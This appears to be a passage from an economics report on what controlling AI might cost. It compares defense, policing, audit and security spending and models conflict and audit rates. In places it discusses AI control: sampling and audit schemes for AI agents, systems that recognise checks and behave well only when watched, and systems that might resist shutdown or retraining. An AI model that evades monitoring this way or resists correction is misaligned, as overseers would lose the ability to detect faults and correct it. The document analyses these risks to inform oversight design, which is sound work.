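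The limited evidence over time points the same way. Total fees fell from 0.063 to 0.059 percent of revenue over the five years to fiscal 2021, according to The Trusted Professional's *Audit Fees Rebound After COVID-Related Decline*. The following year, average fees rose by 11 percent but fees per dollar of revenue fell by 6 percent (Brasseur 2023, *AA report*). These changes also imply an elasticity of about 0.6, and adjusting for that year's high inflation would lower it. IFAC's unweighted American average, however, rose from 0.35 percent in 2013 to 0.39 percent in 2019, so the average company spent a larger share of its revenue on audit even as fees fell relative to total revenue.

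A rule change can outweigh years of such drift. After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the United States passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 404 requires managers to assess the internal controls that keep their accounts accurate, and requires the auditors of larger companies to examine that assessment. *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* (Gates and Leuschner, 2007) reports median fees before and after the requirement took effect. Companies worth more than $1 billion paid 0.07 percent of revenue in 2003. In 2004, those that filed the new reports paid 0.13 percent, while those that did not still paid 0.07 percent. The smallest companies paid 0.64 percent in 2003, and those that filed the reports paid 1.14 percent in 2004.

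Part of that jump was a start-up cost, and Gates and Leuschner note that compliance costs fell after the first year. In *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), the US Government Accountability Office studied 98 companies that lost their exemption from the auditor's examination between 2019 and 2023. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent, in the year of the change. The sample was too small to represent all companies, and auditors do not bill separately for that examination.

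Companies also spend money internally to document and test their controls. GAO cites a 2023 survey in which companies with revenue between $1 billion and $10 billion spent $1 million to $1.3 million on average, while those with more than $10 billion spent about $1.8 million. Spending $1 million would take 0.1 percent of revenue at a company with $1 billion in revenue, while spending $1.8 million would take less than 0.01 percent at one with $20 billion. Complexity also raises the cost. Companies with a single location spent about $700,000 on average, while those with ten or more spent $1.6 million.

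Checking can also expand without any new rule. A member of one company's audit committee told GAO that auditors spent 3,000 hours testing controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, and that fees rose from about $900,000 to $3 million, out of proportion to the company's growth. The member blamed the regulator that inspects auditors. The regulator's officials replied that the standard had not changed since 2007 and that they applied it consistently. This is one company's experience, but it suggests how the audit pattern could fail for AI if inspectors kept asking for more evidence about the same systems.

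Paying for an audit also does not guarantee that it works. GAO describes a 2023 study of companies that later had to correct their accounts. Auditors had warned of weak controls at 34 percent of these companies, while the accounts were wrong or in the year before, and had approved the controls at the other 66 percent.

### Prevention and damage

The spending above goes to prevention and enforcement. Conflict also destroys things and discourages investment, and Skaperdas and Vaidya survey estimates of both the spending and these losses. The estimated losses tend to be larger, though many come from places that suffered unusually badly. In one study of 115 conflicts since the Second World War, affected economies lost a cumulative 13 percent of GDP on average over the ten years after fighting began, and those with civil wars lost 20 percent. A sudden rise in mafia activity in two regions of southern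 Italy lowered GDP per person by an estimated 16 percent, and terrorism in the Basque region of Spain lowered it by about 10 percent in the 1980s and 1990s.

A broader estimate, covering many countries over thirty years, is that conflict reduced welfare as much as an 8 percent loss of consumption would. The loss was typically smaller in rich countries and close to half of consumption in many poor ones. But recovery is possible. Twenty-five years after the Vietnam War, researchers found no lasting differences in poverty or infrastructure between heavily bombed regions and others.

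Some estimates combine prevention and damage. Stiglitz and Bilmes put the cost to the United States of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan at $4 trillion to $6 trillion. Skaperdas and Vaidya convert this to 1.25 to 2 percent of GDP every year, at a 5 percent interest rate. Adding that figure to the share of GDP the United States spends on defense would count some military spending twice.

Skaperdas and Vaidya compare the costs of conflict with the losses caused by taxes and trade restrictions, which economists study much more. Besides moving money to the government, a tax discourages some work and trade that would have benefited everyone involved. Estimates of this extra loss range from 0.5 to 2.48 percent of GDP for taxation, and from 0.01 to 0.2 percent for trade restrictions. World defense spending alone matches the highest estimate, and adding spending on Europe's police, courts and prisons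 would take the total well above it.

The comparison supports the claim that conflict deserves more attention from economists, but the two kinds of loss have different baselines. The loss from taxation is what an economy would gain if its government could raise the same revenue without discouraging economic activity, while a defense budget is what it would gain if nobody threatened anybody. Neither is possible. A country that abolished its army could not count on gaining its whole defense budget, because it might then suffer the damage the army had prevented.

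For the same reason, spending a small share of output on controlling AI would be good news only if losses from theft, misuse and misbehaving systems were also low.

### The shares side by side

The table gives the latest figures. The elasticities are rough, and the one for audit comes mainly from comparing companies of different sizes.

| Category | Share | Share of | Estimated elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
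| Defense, world, 2025 | 2.5% | World GDP | 1.5 (2016–2025); 0.5 (since 1960) |
| Defense, United States, 2025 | 3.1% | US GDP | 0 (1953–2000); 1.2 (1940–2000) |
| Police, courts and prisons, EU, 2023 | 1.4% | EU GDP | 0.3 (2012–2023, including fire services) |
| Private guards' wages, United States | 0.15% | US GDP | No estimate |
| Computer security, world, 2025 | 0.18% | World GDP | Above 3 (2014–2025) |
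| External audit, US-registered companies, 2025 | 0.06% | US GDP | 0.6 |

A country that spent at American levels on defense, guarding and audit, at European levels on policing, and at average levels on computer security would spend about 5 percent of GDP in total. This is within the 2.4 to 12 percent that guard labor would cost at average pay, although these budgets exclude supervisors inside firms.

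Economies have sustained shares of this size for decades, and much larger ones during wars, so spending a few percent of output on controlling AI would be affordable. Whether AI will need that much is harder to infer, because each share reflects a particular opponent, population or set of rules. For example, nobody could have predicted Ukraine's 40 percent from the world average. The share needed for AI likewise depends on how closely controlling it resembles defense, policing or audit.

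Governments also set some of these shares directly, as NATO's members have for defense. Requiring AI companies to spend a fixed percentage of their budgets on safety would likewise keep that share constant by design, and would give them a reason to relabel ordinary engineering as safety work.

Even if AI systems needed as much watching as people do for the same output, the cost could also change very differently over time, because wages rise as a country gets richer while the price of computing has been falling.

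Computer security is the existing category closest to AI control, since it already protects the machines that run AI systems. Part of its 0.18 percent is therefore already AI control spending, and adding a separate figure for AI would count that part twice.

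## How defense models divide resources between production and fighting

Defense spending was 2.5 percent of world output in 2025, but 40 percent of Ukraine's. Economists model such shares by assuming that each side divides its resources between making goods and fighting over the goods both sides make. In the simplest version, the share of resources used for fighting depends on a single number, the decisiveness of conflict. At a common textbook value, that share is 50 percent. Most countries spend far less, and the reasons matter for what it would cost to protect AI systems from determined opponents.

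The economist Trygve Haavelmo published the first model of the choice between production and fighting in 1954. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, report that he thought appropriation was important for understanding economic development, but that other economists ignored his model. Starting in the late 1980s, Jack Hirshleifer and Herschel Grossman revived the idea, and Garfinkel and Skaperdas based their own model on that work.

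### From spending to odds

Every model of this kind needs a contest success function, a formula that turns each side's spending on arms into its chance of winning. The most common one is the ratio form. If the two sides have arms *G₁* and *G₂*, side 1 wins with probability

p₁ = G₁^m / (G₁^m + G₂^m)

where *m* is the decisiveness of conflict. Suppose one side has twice as many arms as the other. It wins 67 percent of the time if *m* is 1, 52 percent if *m* is 0.1 and 89 percent if *m* is 3. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), in *Contest functions*, describe the extremes. As *m* approaches zero the contest becomes a lottery, and as *m* grows without limit it becomes an auction that the bigger spender always wins. The probability can also stand for the share of the prize that each side gets, as long as both sides care only about the average outcome.

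Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed an alternative, the difference form:

p₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(d × (G₂ − G₁)))

Here exp is the exponential function, and *d* measures how much a given lead in arms improves the odds of winning. Under this formula, an army of 200 facing an army of 100 has the same odds as an army of 1,100 facing 1,000. Under the ratio form with *m* at 1, the larger army's odds would be 2 to 1 in the first case and 1.1 to 1 in the second. Hirshleifer suggests that the ratio form suits an open battlefield where both sides are well informed, and that the difference form suits fighting where the losers can find refuge and the winners tire or get distracted.

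The choice of formula determines whether peace is possible. Under the ratio form, if both sides are unarmed, either can take everything with a single weapon, so disarmament cannot last. Under the difference form, the first weapon brings only a limited gain. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, the prize is worth 100 and *d* is 0.04, so the first unit of arms costs 1 and brings an expected gain of 1. Neither side arms, and each keeps 50. Under the ratio form with the same prize and *m* at 1, each side would spend 25 on arms and end up with 25.

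One side may also give in. If the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other, the side that values it more spends about 66 and gets 93 percent of it. The other side spends nothing but keeps 7 percent, because even an unopposed winner cannot find and carry off everything.

### Two equal sides

In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's model, each side splits its resources *R* between arms, *G*, and making goods, *R* − *G*. The goods go into a common pot, and a contest decides who gets it.

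Each side weighs a better chance of winning against a smaller pot. Suppose both sides have the same amount of arms and use the ratio form. One more unit of arms raises a side's chance of winning by *m*/(4*G*), and the pot is worth 2(*R* − *G*), so the expected gain is *m*(*R* − *G*)/(2*G*). That unit of arms also makes the pot one unit smaller, which costs the side half a unit on average because it wins half the time. A side stops arming when the gain equals the cost:

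m(R − G) / (2G) = 1/2

which gives

G = R × m / (m + 1)

Each side spends 50 percent of its resources on arms if *m* is 1, and 9 percent if *m* is 0.1. In both cases, the two sides have the same even chance of winning as if neither had armed, so all of this spending is wasted. Both would gain by disarming, but neither can trust the other to do it.

The share of output spent on arms does not depend on how rich the two sides are. If both become ten times richer, both spend ten times as much on arms, so the output elasticity of arms spending is 1. This result follows from using the ratio formula, in which multiplying both sides' arms by ten leaves the odds unchanged.

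With the difference form, the same calculation gives *G* = *R* − 1/*d* when *R* is above 1/*d*, and no spending on arms otherwise. If 1/*d* is 50, each side spends all its resources beyond the first 50 on arms. Two sides with 50 each therefore spend nothing, two sides with 100 each spend half, and two sides with 1,000 each spend 95 percent. This is hard to believe for large economies, because it assumes that a lead of ten tanks matters as much between armies with thousands of tanks as between armies with twenty. Still, the result means that the model offers little independent evidence for a constant share.

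The share of resources spent on fighting rises with the number of rivals. Garfinkel and Skaperdas extend the ratio form to any number of sides. If *n* equal sides fight over one pot, each spends a share *m*(*n* − 1)/(1 + *m*(*n* − 1)) of its resources on fighting. With *m* at 0.1, the share rises from 9 percent for two sides to 47 percent for ten. They find that forming groups usually reduces the waste, even though the members of a winning group then quarrel over how to divide the prize.

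### When one side is richer

Suppose one side has 120 units of resources, the other has 80, and *m* is 1. The two sides fight over their combined goods, and each gives up one unit of goods for every unit of arms, so both choose 50 units of arms. That is 42 percent of the richer side's resources and 63 percent of the poorer side's. Each has an even chance of winning the remaining 100 units of goods, so the richer side's advantage disappears. Hirshleifer called this tendency the paradox of power.

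The paradox depends on simplifying assumptions. Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that if the sides dislike risk, or if each needs what the other produces, the richer side usually arms more heavily and is more likely to win.

It also breaks down when the gap is wide. With *m* at 1, a side with less than a third of its rival's resources puts everything into arms and still cannot match the rival. The richer side's best response is then

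G₁ = √(R₂² + R₁R₂) − R₂

If the richer side has 100 and the poorer side has 1, the richer side devotes 9 percent of its resources to defense and keeps 90 percent of what it produces. If it then grows to 400 while its rival stays at 1, the share devoted to defense falls to about 5 percent. The amount devoted to defense grows roughly with the square root of the richer side's resources, an elasticity of about 0.5. So a society that outgrows its opponents can devote a falling share of its resources to defense, although even an opponent with a hundredth of its resources requires a substantial share.

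### When one side produces more

The two sides may also differ in how much they can produce from the same resources. Raising arms slightly improves side 1's chance of winning by *m* × *p₁* × *p₂* / *G₁* for each unit, where *p₂* is the rival's chance. Side 1 balances this gain, multiplied by the pot, against the goods it gives up, which matter to it only if it wins. Working this through for both sides gives:

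goods side 1 gives up for arms = m × p₂ × pot

goods side 2 gives up for arms = m × p₁ × pot

The two chances add up to 1, so together the sides give up *m* times the pot, which is *m*/(*m* + 1) of everything they could have produced. This combined share is the same as before, as long as neither side runs out of resources.

Now let each side have 100 units of resources and let *m* be 1. Side 1 makes one unit of goods from each unit of resources, and side 2 makes four. Dividing the first equation by the second gives *G₁*/(4*G₂*) = *G₂*/*G₁*, so side 1 has twice as many arms as side 2 and wins two thirds of the time. Together they could have made 500 units of goods, but they give up half to make arms, which leaves a pot of 250. Side 1 accounts for a third of the lost goods, or 83 units, so it spends 83 percent of its resources on arms. Side 2 accounts for the other 167 units, which takes 42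 percent of its resources.

If side 2 is *r* times as productive, the same steps give

G₁ = 50 × (1 + r) / (1 + √r)

This reaches 100, all of side 1's resources, when 1 + *r* = 2 + 2√*r*, which gives √*r* = 1 + √2, or *r* of about 5.8. Beyond that point the weaker producer makes nothing and gets everything it has by taking it from the other side. The stronger producer still puts 41 percent of its resources into arms however productive it becomes, because higher productivity increases the pot and the output given up for each weapon in the same proportion.

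The less productive side does better in the contest because it gives up less by fighting. Garfinkel and Skaperdas see the same pattern in history, where kings and knights lived better than the peasants who fed them. Skaperdas and Vaidya add that the incentive to fight rather than produce can hold back new technology. The Romans had the water mill by the first century AD, but Europeans did not generally adopt it until the eleventh. Many other things could explain that delay.

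### When one side fights better

Garfinkel and Skaperdas also allow one side's arms to be more effective than the other's, as they might be for a defender behind good cover. Suppose *m* is 1, both sides are equally rich and productive, and each of side 1's weapons is worth four of side 2's. The two balancing equations still hold, so the two sides together still spend 50 percent of their resources on arms. But side 2 now spends 67 percent of its resources to side 1's 33 percent, and still loses two thirds of the time.

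This matters for the control share because only the defender's spending counts toward it. If each of the defender's weapons were worth a hundred of the attacker's, the defender would spend 9 percent and the attacker 91 percent. Conflict would waste as many resources as before, but most of them would be the attacker's.

### Walls and weapons

In the models above, the same arms serve both attack and defense. Grossman and Kim (1995), in *Swords or Plowshares?*, separate offensive weapons from fortifications, which can only protect. They focus on the case where fortifications are strong enough that nobody buys weapons and property is completely secure.

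In a simple example, a defender with goods worth 100 first spends *F* on walls. An attacker then spends *G* on weapons and takes a share *wG*/(*wG* + *F*) of the goods, where *w* is how effective weapons are compared with walls. The first unit of weapons takes goods worth about 100*w*/*F*, and each later unit takes less. If *F* is at least 100*w*, even the first unit isn't worth buying. With *w* at 0.05, the defender can prevent any attack by spending 5 on walls, which is 5 percent of the value of its goods.

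Full protection takes more resources as weapons improve, and once *w* exceeds one half, the defender is better off building less and accepting some losses. When *w* is 1, it puts 25 into walls and loses half its goods. When *w* is 2, it puts in only 12.5 and loses three quarters. A small investment in protection can therefore mean either that defense is easy or that it is nearly hopeless.

Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, model two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. In their model, states do best when defense has a large advantage, because attacks are difficult and a small amount of arms deters them. They do worst when offense has a moderate advantage, because deterrence takes a lot of arms and the wars that still happen are large. When offense has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter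 and less costly.

Protection may also increase suddenly. In *Predation and Accumulation* (1995), Grossman and Kim model a family of producers and a family of predators over many generations. Early generations of producers tolerate some theft. Eventually their property becomes so insecure that one generation builds enough fortifications to stop the theft, and the family's productive wealth then grows more slowly. An elasticity estimated from the earlier generations would not predict this jump.

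### How attack and defense change with scale

The ratio form assumes that the outcome doesn't change when both sides double their spending. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) question this in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* They find that in several kinds of conflict, growth on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. (This is Ben Garfinkel, not Michelle Garfinkel, who coauthored the conflict survey.)

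Their first example is a ground invasion. Suppose a border has ten places where an attacker could cross, no more than 1,000 soldiers can usefully fight at any of them, and attackers need twice as many soldiers as defenders to break through. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly, while the attacker concentrates its forces. With armies of 1,000 each, the attacker sends everyone to one crossing, meets 100 defenders and gets the equivalent of 800 soldiers through. With 2,000 each, 1,200 get through. With 4,000 each, the number falls to 800, and with 5,000 each it is zero, because the defender then has 500 soldiers at every crossing and the attacker cannot fit in enough soldiers to beat them.

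The same pattern applies to software flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders search for them independently. Attackers can use only the flaws they find that defenders have not found and fixed. If each side finds 10, attackers have about 9 usable flaws. That number rises to about 25 if each side finds 50, then falls to about 9 if each finds 90 and to zero if each finds all 100. Better automatic tools for finding flaws could therefore help attackers for a while before they help defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that defenders would benefit sooner if such tools tended to find the same flaws regardless of who used them. Defenders also have to find flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones.

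Defenders don't always catch up as both sides add weapons. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of stopping its target, an average of 2 out of 10 missiles get through, or 20 out of 100. To stop them all, the ship would have to surround itself with a wall of interceptors, which would get in one another's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe think drones might be able to form something like this wall against other drones, but they are unsure.

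When defenders can cover every point of attack, spending on defense has a ceiling. In the invasion example, 5,000 defenders can hold the border against an army of any size, though a longer border would need more. Spending then depends on the number of places to guard, as in policing, rather than on the opponent's effort. For AI systems, those places are every account, program and employee through which someone could reach a model, so an operator could lower the ceiling by reducing their number.

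### Why countries spend far less than the model predicts

For the simple model to produce the world's 2.5 percent, *m* would have to be about 0.026. An army twice the size of its opponent would then win just 50.4 percent of the time. This is not credible, because *On the Production of Victory* (2002), a statistical study of battles between 1600 and 1973, found that having more soldiers remained crucial to success throughout the period. The simple model does better with countries fighting for survival. To produce Ukraine's 40 percent, *m* would have to be about 0.67, which implies that an army twice the size of its opponent would win about 61 percent of the time.

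Peacetime spending is lower partly because most property isn't contested. Skaperdas and Vaidya model two parties who arm only to compete for the part of their joint income that courts, police or treaties don't secure. If arms alone decide who gets the contested income and *m* is 1, the parties together spend half of it on arms. With 95 percent of income secure, that is 2.5 percent of the total, the same as the world's military share. Nobody has measured what fraction of the world's income is secure, so the match proves little, but it shows that ordinary levels of security could explain the lower spending.

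Bargaining reduces spending further. War is destructive and most people dislike risk, so both sides usually prefer a deal to a fight. Skaperdas and Vaidya show that how much they arm then depends on how they make the deal. If the parties split half of the contested income equally and divide the other half in proportion to their arms, they spend half as much on arms as they would if they divided all of it in proportion to arms. In what the economist Thomas Schelling called a "cross-my-heart" society, where everyone keeps their promises, the parties split the income equally and nobody arms.

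Such restraint is fragile when fighting destroys little. In the model, a party facing an unarmed rival could take everything with very few weapons, but it has no reason to if the fight would destroy at least half of the contested income. If fighting would destroy only a tenth, a peaceful deal lasts only if at least 40 percent of the contested income is divided in proportion to each side's arms. The low-destruction case is worrying for AI because stealing a file damages nothing.

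Deterrence also limits how far states arm. Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, models states that build up weapons over many periods. Two equal states can stop arming at the first level where a sudden build-up would no longer give either one enough of an advantage. Grossman, in a paper on territorial disputes, observes that the new border is usually fortified even after a peaceful settlement, and argues that a settlement can hold only if both sides' promises not to attack are credible.

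There is little evidence on the formulas. In 2007, Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of contest success functions. *Technology of military conflict, military spending, and war* (Hwang, 2012) later introduced a more general formula that includes both the ratio and difference forms, and estimated it from seventeenth-century European battles and battles of the Second World War. These estimates describe how troops win battles, not how countries win wars or how attackers break into computer networks, so they cannot supply a value of *m* for AI.

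### What more capable AI would change

The model fits AI best when the opponent is another organization that adapts, such as a foreign intelligence service trying to steal an AI model. Even then it fits only loosely. A thief who copies the AI model leaves the original in place, so the owner loses only exclusive use of it. The thief also adds nothing to the output the two sides are fighting over. Cases where the opponent is an AI system need separate models.

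If AI only made everyone more productive, the share spent on defense would not change under the ratio form, because both sides would have more to spend and more to fight over. The share would change only if AI changed the terms of the contest, which it could do in several ways.

Advanced AI could make conflict more decisive. If a small lead in computing power let one side reliably find flaws that the other had missed, the decisiveness parameter, *m*, would rise. An increase from 0.1 to 0.5 would raise the share of resources each side devotes to fighting from 9 to 33 percent.

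Advanced AI could make more property insecure, because a thief can copy a trained model onto a few disks but can't easily carry off a steel mill. If the contested part of an economy's income grew from 5 to 20 percent and nothing else changed, spending on arms would quadruple. Courts and police would help against domestic thieves, but much less against a foreign government.

AI could also strengthen weak opponents. When *m* is 1, a society spends 9 percent of its resources on defense against a rival with 1 percent as many resources. If cheap AI agents let that rival fight as if it had 4 percent, the society would spend 16 percent.

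Garfinkel and Dafoe also emphasize that new technology can increase the scale of conflict. Besides creating new kinds of attack or making existing ones more effective, it can let both sides do much more of what they already do. They expect scale to matter more as conflict becomes automated, because an extra copy of a program costs so little. The effect on the control share would depend on whether defenders can block every route of attack, as they can with a finite list of software flaws, or whether some fraction of attacks always gets through, as with missiles.

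## How much checking policing and audit models call for

Most of the agents an AI operator has to control work for the operator, so it can decide how often to check them and what happens when a check finds something wrong. Economists have modeled this relationship for criminals, employees, taxpayers and borrowers. In these models, the checker checks anywhere from almost nothing to everything, depending on what the agent stands to lose and on whether the checker wants to deter misconduct or only to find out how common it is.

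### The chance of getting caught

In Becker's model, people break a rule when doing so pays on average. Suppose an agent gains *g* from misconduct that nobody detects and loses *F* if the checker catches it, which happens with probability *p*. The agent will hold back if the expected loss is at least as large as the expected gain:

p × F ≥ (1 − p) × g

which rearranges to

p ≥ g / (g + F)

A 10 percent chance of getting caught is enough to deter a violation if the penalty is nine times the gain, but the chance has to be 80 percent if the penalty is only a quarter of the gain.

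This version assumes that the agent loses the gain when the checker catches it, as when a bank reverses a fraudulent transfer. In Becker's own formula the offender keeps the gain, so the condition is *p* ≥ *g*/*F*. When the penalty is nine times the gain, this raises the required chance of getting caught only from 10 to 11 percent. But when the penalty is a quarter of the gain, the offender still comes out ahead even if it is certain to get caught. The assumption holds for an AI system when its operator can undo the gain, by canceling a payment or deleting bad code, but not when the system has leaked a secret.

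Audits also miss some misconduct. The chance of getting caught is the audit rate multiplied by the chance that an audit finds the misconduct, so a checker that misses half the misconduct in the cases it audits has to audit twice as often to catch as much as one that misses none.

| Penalty | Audit rate needed if checks find everything | Audit rate needed if checks miss half |
|---|---|---|
| 99 times the gain | 1% | 2% |
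| 9 times the gain | 10% | 20% |
| Equal to the gain | 50% | 100% |
| A quarter of the gain | 80% | Checking everything once is not enough |

In the last case, the operator could check everything three times. Three independent checks that each miss half of all misconduct would together find 87.5 percent of it, but they would cost three times as much as a single full check.

*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) applies the first version of the condition to AI agents that propose actions and submit a record of their reasoning that may be randomly audited. The paper also accounts for the effort of writing the record. If the extra work of writing a false record instead of an honest one offsets a fifth of what the agent would gain, the required chance in the 10 percent case falls to 8 percent.

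As an economy grows, the required audit rate stays the same only if penalties grow with the gains from misconduct. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) gives examples of two real penalty rules that differ in this respect. China fines unlicensed exporters five to ten times their illicit turnover, so a 10 to 20 percent chance of getting caught is enough to deter an illicit sale of any size. Virginia makes toll evaders pay the toll plus a fee of up to $100. At the full fee, a chance of about 5 percent would deter someone from evading a $5 toll, but a $50 toll would require 33 percent. If AI systems handle larger sums while penalties stay fixed, the share of their work that needs checking will rise.

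### Heavy penalties and rare checks

Becker pointed out that the cheapest way to deter offenders who care only about the average outcome is to combine a tiny chance of detection with an enormous fine, because heavier fines can replace costly checks. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, add that the fine can't exceed what the offender owns. They also show that the best policy leaves some harmful acts undeterred, because deterring the last few costs more than the harm they do.

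Governments don't go this far for several reasons. Becker notes that judges commonly believe offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment, and early studies of American felonies supported this view. If they're right, a rare, heavy penalty would deter less than a frequent, light one with the same average. Polinsky and Shavell mention that harsh penalties may make juries less willing to convict and offenders more careful to avoid detection. Harsh penalties could also make an AI system more careful to avoid detection if it were able to hide its actions.

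A heavy penalty can also leave the checker with less reason to check. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, model a pair of AI systems: a solver that answers questions and an auditor that decides whether to send an answer for closer review. Both learn from rewards in training. The solver gains something from giving a persuasive but wrong answer, and it loses reward if a review exposes the answer. The auditor earns a reward for each bad answer it catches, but it pays a cost for every audit and an extra cost for each false alarm. The two are in balance when

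audit rate = solver's gain / reward lost when caught

share of good answers = (reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm)

The solver's penalty appears only in the first equation. Suppose the solver gains 1 from a bad answer and loses 10 if caught, while the auditor gains 10 for a catch, loses 1 for each audit and loses another 5 for a false alarm. The auditor then checks 10 percent of answers, and 60 percent of answers are good. Doubling the penalty halves the audit rate to 5 percent but leaves the share of good answers at 60 percent, because the auditor checks less as soon as the solver starts giving more good answers.

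An operator can avoid this by committing to an audit rate in advance. Das, Yu and Zhang assume such a commitment and find that a higher penalty or a cheaper audit then never makes the operator worse off. Agarwal and colleagues instead adjust both systems' rewards throughout training. In their experiments with a small language model, this reduced confidently wrong answers on programming tests by up to 52 percent. They did not test how much auditing a larger system would need.

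### Supervision and pay

Employers can rarely fine their workers, but they can dismiss them. The labor discipline model, on which Bowles and Jayadev based their count of guard labor, describes how employers combine this threat with supervision. To make dismissal costly, the employer pays more than the worker could get elsewhere. Let *v* be the value to the worker of having the job and *z* the value of the worker's situation after losing it. The worker increases effort until

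discomfort of a little more effort = resulting fall in the chance of dismissal × (v − z)

Closer supervision, *s*, increases how much a little extra effort reduces the risk of dismissal. A higher wage works by raising *v*, and unemployment works by lowering *z*. For example, if slacking is worth $1,000 to a worker and losing the job would cost $20,000, supervisors have to make dismissal at least 5 percentage points more likely for those who slack. If better pay raises the cost of losing the job to $40,000, 2.5 points are enough.

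A profit-seeking employer spends on wages and supervision until the last dollar spent on each brings the same extra effort. At that point, moving a dollar from supervision to wages would leave both effort and the employer's costs unchanged. Society would benefit, because supervision uses up labor and higher wages don't, but the employer has no reason to count that benefit. Bowles and Jayadev conclude that private employers use "too much stick, not enough carrot". If they are right, today's firms spend more on supervision than their output requires, and using them as a benchmark would overstate how much checking AI needs.

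### What an AI system can lose

These models all assume that agents want something. Kolt (2025) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that rewards and punishments designed for people fit AI agents poorly, because AI agents do not value money or freedom by default. Designing them to value these things could make matters worse, since an agent that cared about its own money would have a conflict of interest with its owner, and one that valued its freedom might resist being shut down. Kolt also points out that many failures come from a lack of competence, which incentives don't fix.

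*Teaming Up with AI* (2026) recommends the opposite approach of treating AI agents as rational players and paying them for performance. It argues that agents will act more like rational players as they improve. The two positions are closer than they seem if the payment goes to the company selling the AI service, because a contract that pays only for correct work gives that company a reason to check the work, whatever the AI system values.

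The closest thing to a penalty for an AI system is a training update that makes the detected behavior less likely. The update changes the agent itself, whereas a fine gives the same agent a reason to hold back. It deters a system only if the system acts to avoid being changed, which would itself be worrying. A system with its own goals might also respond to other threats, and *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that credible sanctions could keep even a misaligned system within the law.

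If a system would gain from misconduct and has nothing to lose, *F* is zero and the required chance of getting caught is 100 percent. The operator would have to check every action and undo the harmful ones. Where harm can't be undone, the check has to come before the action. Control spending would then grow in proportion to the number of actions, as in the policing pattern. If training has left a system with no reason to misbehave, however, *g* is zero and checking only has to find mistakes.

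Liability can reduce the checking regulators need to do because developers and users do care about money. A government can fine the company responsible and leave it to decide how closely to check its systems. Polinsky and Shavell show that the fine should equal the harm divided by the chance of detection. If a system causes $1 million of harm and regulators detect one case in ten, a $10 million fine makes the company pay for the full harm on average. The company will then pay for any monitoring that costs less than the harm it prevents, and regulators can inspect companies instead of billions of individual actions.

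This works less well for companies with few assets. A company with $2 million can't pay a $10 million fine, so at the same 10% detection rate it expects to pay at most $200,000 for causing $1 million of harm. Regulators would have to detect half of all cases to raise that expected payment to $1 million. They could check less if such companies had to carry insurance, though the insurer would then do some of the checking.

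Victims can also reduce the cost of enforcement. Polinsky and Shavell observe that private lawsuits work well when victims know who harmed them, which saves the government the work of finding out. People would know whom to sue if their own AI assistant lost their savings, but probably not if an unidentified agent emptied their bank account.

Enforcement costs also depend on whether deterrence works. Polinsky and Shavell (1990), in *Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines*, distinguish fixed costs from costs that rise with the number of offenders. Building an AI monitor is mostly a fixed cost, while the cost of investigating violations rises with their number. A well-behaved population of AI systems would therefore be cheaper to police than a badly behaved one of the same size with the same monitors.

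### When a sample is enough

A checker who only wants to know whether a fault exists can manage with far fewer checks. Suppose a fault occurs at random in a fraction *q* of a system's actions. The chance that *n* random checks all miss it is (1 − *q*)^*n*. To be 95 percent confident of finding at least one case, this chance has to be no more than 5 percent, which gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q) ≈ 3 / q

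About 3,000 random checks give a 95 percent chance of catching, at least once, a fault that occurs once in a thousand actions. That is 0.3 percent of a million actions but only 0.0003 percent of a billion. If each check has a 50 percent chance of recognizing the fault, the number doubles to 6,000.

Deterrence has no such economy of scale when each action is a separate opportunity to misbehave. If each action must have a 10 percent chance of being checked, a billion actions require 100 million checks. Copies of one AI system may be an exception, because an operator that finds a fault in one copy can retrain or withdraw them all. If a system misbehaved 10,000 times, an operator checking one action in a thousand would almost certainly find at least one case. A system that misbehaved only once would have a 99.9 percent chance of going undetected.

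Sampling is therefore a poor defense against rare catastrophes. Suppose one action in a billion causes $100 billion of damage. Under the sampling rule, finding a single case takes 3 billion checks, and by then several catastrophes have probably happened. The expected damage is $100 per action, so checking every action beforehand would be worthwhile if a reliable check cost less than that. Operators could save money by fully checking only the actions that can do great harm, such as large payments or changes to a power grid, and sampling the rest. Control spending would then depend on how many dangerous actions AI systems take, and that number could grow faster or slower than output.

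The rule also fails if the sample differs from ordinary use. A system might pass 3,000 tests because its faults never appear under test conditions. If 5 percent of real tasks involve conditions the tests left out, and the system fails on a tenth of those tasks, its overall failure rate is 0.5 percent, five times what the tests seemed to rule out. Sampling from real use avoids this problem, but only for conditions that have occurred so far.

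A system that behaves differently when checked is even harder to audit. If it recognizes 99 percent of checks and behaves well during them, only one check in a hundred is informative, and finding a one-in-a-thousand fault takes about 300,000 checks instead of 3,000. If it recognizes every check, no number of checks will find the fault. One remedy is to record all actions and choose which to check after the system has acted. This requires complete records and a checker who can recognize misconduct in them, and it doesn't prevent harm that occurs before the check.

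### Checking only some reports

A checker can also use an agent's own reports to decide what to audit. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considers an investor who finances a borrower's project. The borrower can see the project's return, but the investor must pay for an expensive audit to learn it. Under certain assumptions, the best arrangement without random audits is an ordinary loan. The borrower owes a fixed amount, and the investor audits only if the borrower claims to be unable to pay it.

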